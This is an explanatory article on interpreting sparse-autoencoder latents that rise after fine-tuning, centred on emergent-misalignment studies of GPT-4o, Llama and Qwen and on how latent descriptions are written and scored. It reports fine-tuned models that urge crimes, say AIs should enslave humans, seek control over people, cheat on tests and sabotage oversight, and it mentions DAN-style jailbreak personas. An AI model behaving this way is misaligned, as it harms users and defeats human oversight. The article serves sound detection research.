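# Interpreting latents that rise after fine-tuning: how activation differences become explanations of changed behaviour

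## What does it mean that a latent rose after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, or to adapt an assistant to one kind of work. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, and often changes more than the developer intended. One way to find out why comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers split the model's internal activity into many components, called latents, measure how active each one is before and after fine-tuning, and examine the ones whose activity rose.

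Much of the evidence on this method concerns emergent misalignment, which is broad malicious behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, in some cases asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Models trained on secure code showed nothing similar, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code with users who had explicitly asked for the vulnerabilities, so insecure code alone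 does not produce the effect.

The training examples contain nothing about enslaving anyone, so an explanation has to come from inside the model. Researchers call the comparison of two related models *model diffing*, after the "diff", the list of changed lines that programmers review before accepting a new version of a program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. An early public description, in safety researcher Evan Hubinger's post about the views of that team's leader, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), defines model diffing as a systematic way to find what differs between models in terms of high-level concepts. Lindsey and colleagues hope that an auditor could use it to review how a model has changed since the last deployed version, much as programmers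 use a diff.

### Activations instead of weights

A software diff is readable because source code is readable. Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives an equally complete record of the change, but that record is a huge number of small adjustments, and a single weight can take part in processing all kinds of text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a network to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. On that comparison, a table of weight changes is like a diff of two compiled programs, which is exact but which almost nobody can read.

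Researchers therefore look at what the weights do to a particular text. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running total of the original vector and all earlier layers' outputs the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. In Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines, an activation has 1,152 numbers.

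Reading those numbers one at a time does not help much, because the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. If an engineer rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so the 17th number has no meaning of its own. Another problem is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. The features' directions then have to overlap, so a reading along one picks up some of the others.

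The single neurons inside a layer may be a better starting point than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) form as sparse a basis as the learned dictionaries built to replace them. That result doesn't cover the coordinates of the residual stream, where researchers usually learn a set of directions from data.

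### The sparse autoencoder

The tool for learning the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, define it with two functions. The encoder turns an activation $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a much longer list of $M$ latent activations:

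$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ in training. The function $\sigma$ keeps the latent activations at zero or above and, together with the training objective, makes nearly all of them zero. Early SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values, and JumpReLU, the choice in Gemma Scope, zeroes every value below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent. Training then minimises two costs at once, the error of the reconstruction and the number of active latents:

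$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The second term, which keeps only a few latents active at once, is meant to make the latents interpretable. Because there are more latents than dimensions, many different dictionaries could reconstruct the activations well. Sparsity favours directions that recur across many texts, and researchers hope these correspond to something a person can recognise. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE trained for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at any token.

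A latent is one entry in this dictionary. Its activation $f_i(x)$ is a number that is zero at most tokens. When the latent is active, it adds its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by the activation, to the reconstruction. Each latent also has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) calls the encoder direction the detection direction and the decoder direction the representation direction. In Gemma Scope every decoder direction has length one, so a latent's activation, or "strength", is the length of the vector it adds.

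Many papers call these components features. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" is also used for the concepts that researchers suppose the language model itself represents. Whether a given latent matches such a concept has to be established case by case.

### One dictionary for two models

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually keeps its architecture, so activations from the same layer of the two models have the same number of dimensions, and after modest training most directions should still mean the same thing. A researcher can therefore freeze one SAE, run it on both models' activations and compare the outputs latent by latent. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* points out that when the SAE is fixed, any change in its output must come from the language model and not from the SAE adapting to it.

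Researchers have a standard test for whether the old dictionary still fits. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports this test for an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no chat training. Over 409,000 tokens of web text, the prediction loss rose by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model. Neither increase is small, but they are nearly equal, so the dictionary describes the chat model about as well as it describes the base model.

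Web text is an easy case, since a chat model differs most from its base in conversation. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used 1,024 replies generated by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to compare SAEs trained on the base model with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-model SAEs increased the loss almost as little as the chat-model SAEs, but their reconstructions missed more of the variation in the activations. The team guesses that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features that the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

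If fine-tuning changes behaviour by reusing features the model already had, a frozen dictionary suits the job, though it has no latents for features that fine-tuning created. Lindsey and colleagues describe the method similarly, as showing how the fine-tuned model recruits old abstractions in new contexts. Their own crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on both models, can have latents specific to one of them. OpenAI's researchers accepted the frozen dictionary's limitation deliberately. They trained their SAE on the base model underneath GPT-4o, then applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that the team chose the base model because they supposed the features behind the model's generalisation had formed in pre-training.

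### The activation difference

With one dictionary and two models, "this latent rose" has an exact meaning. For latent $i$, take its average activation over a set of tokens in the fine-tuned model and subtract its average in the original model:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{ft}}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\text{ft}}} f_i\big(x_t^{\text{ft}}\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_{\text{orig}}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\text{orig}}} f_i\big(x_t^{\text{orig}}\big)$$

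Here $T_{\text{ft}}$ and $T_{\text{orig}}$ are all the tokens, across all the prompts, that each model processes. The two sets are the same when both models process the same text. Wang and colleagues compute the activation difference $\Delta_i$ this way, leaving out the system message (the developer's standing instructions at the top of a chat). They then rank the latents by $\Delta_i$ and keep the top 1,000 for closer study. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) also ranks latents by fine-tuned minus original activation and keeps 1,000, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text.

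*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses the phrase in a second sense, for the raw vector left after subtracting one model's activation from the other's. It then feeds this vector to an SAE trained on such differences. Because $\sigma$ is not linear, encoding two activations and then subtracting generally gives a different result from subtracting first and then encoding.

The order of averaging and encoding matters for the same reason. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts, then encodes the average. Suppose a latent's value before the ReLU is 5 on 2% of tokens and −1 on the rest. Encoding each token and then averaging gives 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. Encoding the average activation gives zero, because the average value before the ReLU is 0.10 − 0.98 = −0.88, which the ReLU sets to zero. Encoding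 the average can therefore miss a latent that activates strongly but rarely.

The result also depends on the choice of text. Wang and colleagues mostly use 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, but they also try a single prompt and, separately, the fine-tuning data itself. Prompts that draw out misaligned answers pick out what is active when the model misbehaves, while neutral prompts are better suited to finding a change that is always present. If each model writes its own answers, the two averages cover different words, which may account for some of the difference. If the average pools all tokens, one answer of 900 tokens counts as much as nine answers of 100. Formatting tokens also need care. Lieberum and colleagues left the tokens that open the user's turn out of their chat-model training because those tokens have much larger activations than the rest and are the same in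 every document.

Using the mean is a choice, and it leaves out a lot of information. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers for two latents and assumes, for simplicity, that each latent's strength is the same every time it fires.

| | Share of tokens on which it fires | Strength when it fires | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A, original model | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Latent A, fine-tuned model | 4% | 5 | 0.20 |
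| Latent B, original model | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Latent B, fine-tuned model | 50% | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Latents A and B both have an activation difference of 0.10, and both means doubled, so neither the difference nor the ratio distinguishes them. Over 10,000 tokens, latent A goes from firing 200 times to 400, at full strength each time, and a researcher would want to read the passages where it has started to fire. Latent B fires 5,000 times in both models but more strongly after fine-tuning, so there may be no particular passage to look at.

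A little algebra separates the two. The mean is the firing frequency $p$ times the average strength $s$, and its change splits exactly into a part due to frequency and a part due to strength:

$$p's' - ps = (p' - p)\,\frac{s + s'}{2} \;+\; (s' - s)\,\frac{p + p'}{2}$$

For latent A, the first part is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 and the second is zero. For latent B, the first is zero and the second is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Ranking latents by firing frequency would find A but miss B, and ranking by peak activation would do the reverse. Ranking by the mean finds both, but it favours latents that already fired often or strongly. A third latent that never fired in the original model, but fires at strength 5 on 1% of tokens in the fine-tuned one, would have an activation difference of only 0.05. It would rank below A and B even though it is the only one of the three that is new on this text.

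Suppose latent A tops the list for a model that has started to give malicious advice. We don't yet know what the latent represents, because the SAE supplies a direction and some numbers but no name. We also don't know why its activation rose. The training may have strengthened it, or the fine-tuned model may just write more of the kind of text on which the latent always fired. Finally, we don't know whether the latent affects the behaviour. Shi and colleagues warn that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well. Latent A could track the malicious advice closely without helping to produce it.

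## How does a ranked list become an explanation?

Wang and colleagues turned a ranked list of latents into an explanation for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and several later studies have reused their procedure.

They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong answers in any one area became broadly misaligned, and copies fine-tuned on the correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the study, a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The copy fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance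 advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The team ranked the latents on 44 prompts from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues' first report of the effect. The prompts include questions about what the model would do as ruler of the world and whether it is safe to go scuba diving without training. GPT-4o used a written rubric to grade the answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and the team counted a 4 or 5 as misaligned. They discarded refusals and answers that were garbled, off topic or absurd, then sampled new ones, so the misalignment score is the percentage of intelligible, serious answers that were misaligned.

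The SAE reads the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. For each latent, Wang and colleagues computed the activation difference in nine misaligned models, one fine-tuned on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and averaged the nine results. They named each latent by its rank, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest average rise. They say that a single misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant latents.

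They tested each of the top 1,000 latents by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs. The direction was the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, added at every token:

$$x_t \;\leftarrow\; x_t + \alpha\, m\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $m$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. In the first round $\alpha$ was 0.4 for every latent, so the added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up on the latents that fell, specifies that the typical length is the median.

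The team then ran a finer test on the 40 latents that drew the most misaligned answers from the original GPT-4o. For each latent, they tried fifteen strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This limit is necessary because adding almost any direction strongly enough ruins a model's output. The test therefore measures how much misalignment a direction can produce while the text stays mostly coherent. The team kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, then subtracted their directions, one at a time, in the misaligned models.

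Steering with latent #10 raised the original GPT-4o's misalignment score from zero to 57%. In the same comparison, eight models fine-tuned on wrong advice scored between 56% and 71%, and the one fine-tuned on insecure code scored 20%. Adding one vector therefore raised the original model's score about as much as fine-tuning it on thousands of examples of bad advice. The effect drops off quickly down the list of ten, with scores of 43%, 38%, 23% and 15% for the next four latents and between 6% and 9% for the last five.

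Subtracting the direction of latent #10 from the misaligned models also reduced their misalignment, though more in some models than in others. According to OpenAI's summary, it removed almost all the misalignment from the insecure-code model but not from the model fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The summary also describes steering as a blunt instrument, because answers are sometimes incoherent or break off abruptly when the steering is strong enough to produce misalignment.

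The ranking alone would not have picked out these ten. None of the nine latents that rose most made the final set, but #10, #340 and #573 did. The team tested only latents in the top 1,000, so it may have missed some that steer the model strongly but rose less.

### Ten descriptions

The team interpreted the latents only after steering. They collected each latent's top-activating examples, the passages on which it is most active, from WebText, a public collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They read these passages themselves and had OpenAI's o3 model describe them. They also used the logit lens, which identifies the output words that a latent's decoder direction most promotes.

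| Latent | Description | Some of the words it promotes | Misalignment score of GPT-4o when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, executions | 57% |
| #89 | Satirical bad advice that encourages unethical or reckless schemes | align, mission, cycles | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | fake, pretend, Galileo | 38% |
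| #55 | Sarcasm in fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter | magically, idiot, scheme | 23% |
| #340 | "What not to do": the opposite of common sense, stated sarcastically | misuse, prematurely, dishonest | 15% |
| #274 | Conflict in fan fiction | punish, creepy, sinister | 9% |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | liberated, unlike, rescued | 8% |
| #249 | Understatement in fictional narratives | casually, harmless, accident | 7% |
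| #269 | Scathing reviews | miserable, pathetic, dreadful | 6% |
| #573 | First-person reflective prose and dialogue | relish, joy, paradox | 6% |

The descriptions vary in quality. For the scathing-reviews latent, the promoted words match the passages. For latent #89, the passages are long stretches of sarcastic advice, but the promoted words "align", "mission" and "cycles" are hard to connect with sarcasm. The description of #401 is so broad that it would fit much fiction.

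Many of these latents are hard to interpret partly because they track a property of a whole passage, such as its tone. They stay active over long stretches of text, and the words where they peak often have no obvious connection to the description. Six of the ten relate at least loosely to sarcasm, so the SAE may have split one concept into six. The team compared their decoder directions and found them significantly more alike than those of random latents, but not equivalent.

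### The case for a "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues call latent #10 the "toxic persona" latent and give five kinds of evidence for the name, three of which concern what activates the latent.

On web text, which the base model learned from, the latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. One top passage is a transcript of captured German airmen in the Second World War joking about shooting up mansions. In conversations with the chat version of GPT-4o, the latent is most active on passages users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training.

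The third piece of evidence is a numerical test on jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who has no rules, while others use a different pretext, such as historical research. The team took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini pick out the prompts that describe a transgressive persona in detail. They then measured how well the latent's peak activation on each prompt separated these persona jailbreaks from the rest. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak has a higher peak than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks.

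The other two kinds of evidence concern what the latent does to the output. GPT-4o steered with latent #10 writes like a comically evil character. When a user offered it one wish, it wished for unlimited control over the lives of all people. The logit lens for this latent gives words about killing, attacks and executions.

All this makes "toxic" a safe description. "Persona" is a stronger claim, because it implies the latent represents a character with consistent traits and not just nasty content. The 0.93 is the best evidence for it, since both groups in that comparison are jailbreaks and differ mainly in whether they describe a character. But detailed character prompts are probably longer than average, and a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher, which could explain some of the separation. Some of the top-activating examples also fit the name only loosely. One is a news report about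 an annual award for sexist remarks, and another is a user's request to make a hateful passage more offensive. OpenAI's summary calls the same latent "misaligned persona", so the wording was partly a choice.

### Why narrow training spread

Wang and colleagues used their description of the latents to explain emergent misalignment. They suggest that a language model learns in pre-training to represent many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones, because its training text is full of them. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for giving wrong advice, and one way to make such advice more probable is to activate a character who would give it. The team found that steering the original model with latent #10 lowers the training loss on the wrong-advice datasets. The same character would also recommend robbing a bank and want to rule the world, so the model acquires those behaviours too, although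 no training example contained them.

Some support for this account comes from experiments that used no latents. The team trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the team argues that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. O3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and after this training it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona there, or AntiGPT and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), characters known from jailbreaks. Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

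The team calls the account plausible, which seems right because it explains why very different kinds of bad data have similar effects, and why the model's later behaviour can be so different from what it learned to do.

### How well the explanation fits

If a toxic persona causes emergent misalignment, latent #10 should rise in misaligned models and stay low in others. Across the advice and code models in the main experiment, the size of its rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the latent was chosen from a ranking based on several of those same misaligned models, so results on other training data are more informative.

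In one experiment, the team kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. Latent #10 had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. The team therefore proposes watching such latents during training as an early warning. They knew which latent to watch because they had found it in fully misaligned models, and the satire latents were less useful for spotting bad data. This is evidence that a latent can give early warning of a problem already studied, but a developer would still have to find the latent for a new problem.

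Some evidence suggests that the warning extends to neighbouring problems. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat, for example by altering or skipping the tests meant to check them. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation but sabotaged human oversight in 45.7% of a set of test scenarios, against 22.9% for a control copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned in the same way on honest solutions. Latent #10 was more active in the cheating model than in the control. The team repeated the whole procedure on the cheating model and, among its top 100 latents, found one for characters who lie and another for descriptions of crimes. Steering the original GPT-4o with either latent raised its scores on all three of the team's tests for deceptive behaviour.

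The result was different when the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on several human-written datasets of code and mathematics, some good and some deliberately bad. Several of the models had moderate or high misalignment scores, but they were also incoherent. When the team stopped training early enough to keep the models coherent, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset. Bad data led to only slightly more misalignment than good data, and latent #10 barely rose.

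A model fine-tuned on ordinary Python functions advised a user to urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour, and the grader marked the answer as misaligned. The team suspects that this is a separate effect, in which fine-tuning on text unlike the model's own makes its answers garbled and provocative, and a few are coherent enough to count as malicious. If the team is right, the latent distinguished two effects that the misalignment score did not separate. The result also limits the explanation to the synthetic data on which the team found it. The team does not rule out that more clearly malicious human data would produce genuine misalignment.

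The explanation is weakest for particular misbehaviours. The team tested the fine-tuned models on a wider set of prompts, with categories ranging from illegal recommendations to false facts, and compared the results with the effect of steering the original GPT-4o with each latent. No latent reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model. Steering with latent #10 raised illegal recommendations from 0% to 54% but did not increase factual errors. Models fine-tuned on wrong advice scored between 61% and 92% for factual errors, while the highest score from any of the ten latents was 22%, from #31. The latent for scathing reviews hardly affects overall misalignment, but it made GPT-4o rank résumés wrongly 77% of the time, which its description gave no reason to expect. None of the other nine latents exceeded 30% on that task.

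Some of the matches do make sense. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tends to raise latents #31 and #55, which both relate to sarcasm, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tends to raise #249, which relates to understatement. Latent #55 is the most effective at steering GPT-4o towards satirical or absurd answers, and the models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice give more of those answers (4% to 14%, against 0% to 3% for subtly wrong advice). The comparison rests on one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues regard it as suggestive. A complete match would be surprising anyway, because fine-tuning changes many latents at once and steering changes one.

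### Starting without the answer

The 44 prompts exist because someone had already noticed the misbehaviour, but an auditor checking a new model usually has no such prompts. To test how much the procedure depended on them, the team repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, with 100 random examples from each of the nine datasets.

The four strongest latents stayed fairly high. Latent #10 fell to 58th place, #89 moved to 73rd, #31 to 45th and #55 to 47th. The other six ranked lower: #249 and #269 were near 320th, #401 was 573rd, #340 was 795th, and #274 and #573 dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who read the top 100 descriptions would have found the toxic persona and three kinds of sarcasm, and might have become suspicious. But the list would also have included about 96 other latents, and the auditor would have had no test to show which ones mattered. Steering can show that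 a latent drives a behaviour only if the behaviour can be measured. The team says it does not know how this step would work without an evaluation.

The team acknowledges other advantages too. A grading model could easily detect the misbehaviour, which appeared without much sampling. The fine-tuning was short, so the model's internal representations stayed close to the original and an ordinary SAE still fitted them. The data were narrow and the change in behaviour was large, so the responsible latents should be among the most conspicuous changes. The post-training of a released model is longer and broader, and the team thinks it might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

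### The same search in Llama and Qwen

GPT-4o's weights and the SAE are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the study exactly. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports what Arditi and Chen call a partial replication, using two smaller models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did the work in May 2025, the month before OpenAI published its study, and stopped when they learned of that study.

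Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made both models misaligned. The SAEs have 131,072 latents and were trained on the chat models rather than the base models. Their training text was mostly web pages and chats, with about 0.5% misalignment data.

Their ranking also differs. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer begins. They then averaged over the prompts and subtracted one mean from the other, which gives a single vector $\delta$ for the whole change. Each latent's score is the cosine similarity between $\delta$ and its decoder direction:

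$$s_i = \frac{\delta \cdot d_i}{\lVert \delta \rVert\, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the activations moved exactly in the latent's direction and 0 if they moved at right angles to it. Both models have read the same words at this point, so differences in what they write afterwards cannot affect the score. But the calculation does not use the SAE's encoder, so a latent that was not active on any prompt can still score well because its direction resembles that of the change.

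Arditi and Chen took the 200 highest-scoring latents at each layer and steered with them on 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet. They measured how much the probability of the misaligned option changed. The effects were strongest in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and 11 to 15 of Qwen, and they concentrated on layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen. They reviewed the latents in those two layers by hand, using the steering results along with descriptions and misalignment ratings from Anthropic's Claude, and picked ten from each model.

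The highest cosine similarity between any of the ten Llama latents and the change in activations is 0.134. That is more than eight times the typical value for two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space, but the latent's direction still accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of the change. So fine-tuning on bad medical advice evidently moved the activations in many other ways.

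The chosen latents appear to represent familiar themes. Llama has one that is active on DAN prompts asking the model to be evil, one for AntiGPT and opposites in general, and others for manipulation, scams and toxic speech. Qwen has two for sarcasm, one for fictional villains and one for cruelty. When Llama's latent for nonsense was turned up, the model's advice on making a quick buck began with folding a paper clip 17 times to open a temporal rift.

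Arditi and Chen then ablated (removed) all ten latents from each misaligned model at the chosen layer. The models gave misaligned answers significantly less often, though they still gave some, and they remained coherent. Arditi and Chen conclude that the latents play a significant role but "do not capture the full story". To their surprise, the same latents in Llama also rose considerably after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice.

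Two teams found jailbreak characters and sarcasm in three different models, using different SAEs and different rankings, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on one dictionary. The agreement in the descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arditi and Chen chose their latents partly for sounding relevant to misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly selects by hand from the 200 latents that rose most in each training domain, giving priority to descriptions that mention jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation or mockery. Wang and colleagues steered first and read the descriptions afterwards, so they could find sarcasm without expecting it. When researchers select by description, an error in a description can change which latents they study.

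## How is a latent given a description, and how far can the description be trusted?

A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, and they come without labels, so researchers have a language model write most of the descriptions, a method called automated interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published an open pipeline for it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on text from a large web collection and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave a larger Llama model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description of the pattern. They put the cost at about $200 per million latents.

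### Which passages to read

Many studies rely on top-activating examples because the strongest activations should show most clearly what a latent represents. But these examples are a tiny fraction of the latent's activations. If a latent fires on 0.05% of 10 million tokens, it fires 5,000 times, and the ten strongest cases are 0.2% of those. Top examples are especially unhelpful when a latent has risen by firing more often at low strength, because they would include none of the new activity.

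Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a latent's top examples with descriptions written from examples across its whole range of activation. For one latent, the top examples gave "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also contained "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and the resulting broader description was much better at predicting where the latent fires. For another latent, the top examples gave the better description. They were clearly about food and leftovers, while the wider sample led the model to write something vague about prepositions and articles.

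Sampling examples from the whole activation range scored better on average, but mixing in top-activating examples seems sensible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range.

### What the latent does to the output

Passages show when a latent fires, but an explanation of changed behaviour also needs to cover what the latent does once it is active. The logit lens gives a quick estimate. It multiplies the decoder direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses at its last step to turn an activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

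$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before that step. The tokens that the direction most promotes have the highest numbers in $w$. The calculation skips every layer between the SAE and the output, so it works less well early in the network. That may be why some of the words promoted by GPT-4o's middle-layer latents were so hard to connect with the descriptions.

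Steering accounts for the layers that the logit lens skips. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, held a latent at a high value on 32 random prompts, recorded which tokens' scores changed most, and had GPT-4o mini describe the list. A researcher can also let the steered model write freely and read the result. Both methods make the latent much more active than normal, including in places where it would usually be inactive, so its effect in ordinary use may be weaker or different.

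Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that fires on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, these two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers also compared passage-based and logit-lens descriptions for 100 latents from Gemma Scope. The two were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the logit-lens description was a more general version of the passage-based one.

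Output-based descriptions can also help with latents that never fire on the chosen text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that the public site Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens those latents promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. A latent that never fires on an ordinary text collection can therefore still fire on other inputs, which matters when fine-tuning moves a model onto unusual text.

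### Scoring a description

The usual test is to give the description to a second model and have it predict where the latent fires. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for single neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons and said in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly.

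Paulo and colleagues replaced this with cheaper yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the scorer reads a passage and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Suppose a scorer takes the description "text about war" and judges 100 passages on which a latent fires and 100 on which it does not:

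| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts that it fires | 70 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Scorer predicts that it does not | 30 false negatives | 90 true negatives |

The balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{70}{100} + \frac{90}{100}\right) = 0.80$$

The scorer's positive predictions would be much less reliable on ordinary text than in this test, where it scores 0.80 and guessing would score 0.50. Half the test passages activate the latent, but very few passages in ordinary text do. If the latent fires on one passage in 1,000, it fires on 1,000 passages in a million. At the same error rates as in the test, the scorer would correctly pick out 700 of those and wrongly pick out 99,900 of the other 999,000, so more than 99% of its positive predictions would be wrong.

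The result also depends on which inactive passages are used. Random ones are rarely about war, so the test would not reveal that the latent fires only on naval battles. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder passages, where the latent being tested is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction fires. If those passages raised the false positives from 10 to 60, the balanced accuracy would fall to 0.55.

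In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. A typical description therefore helps predict when the latent fires, but those predictions are often wrong.

A scorer can do well on fuzzing tests without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The site had cropped most of the passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read it. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 if the marks in the inactive passages are placed at random.

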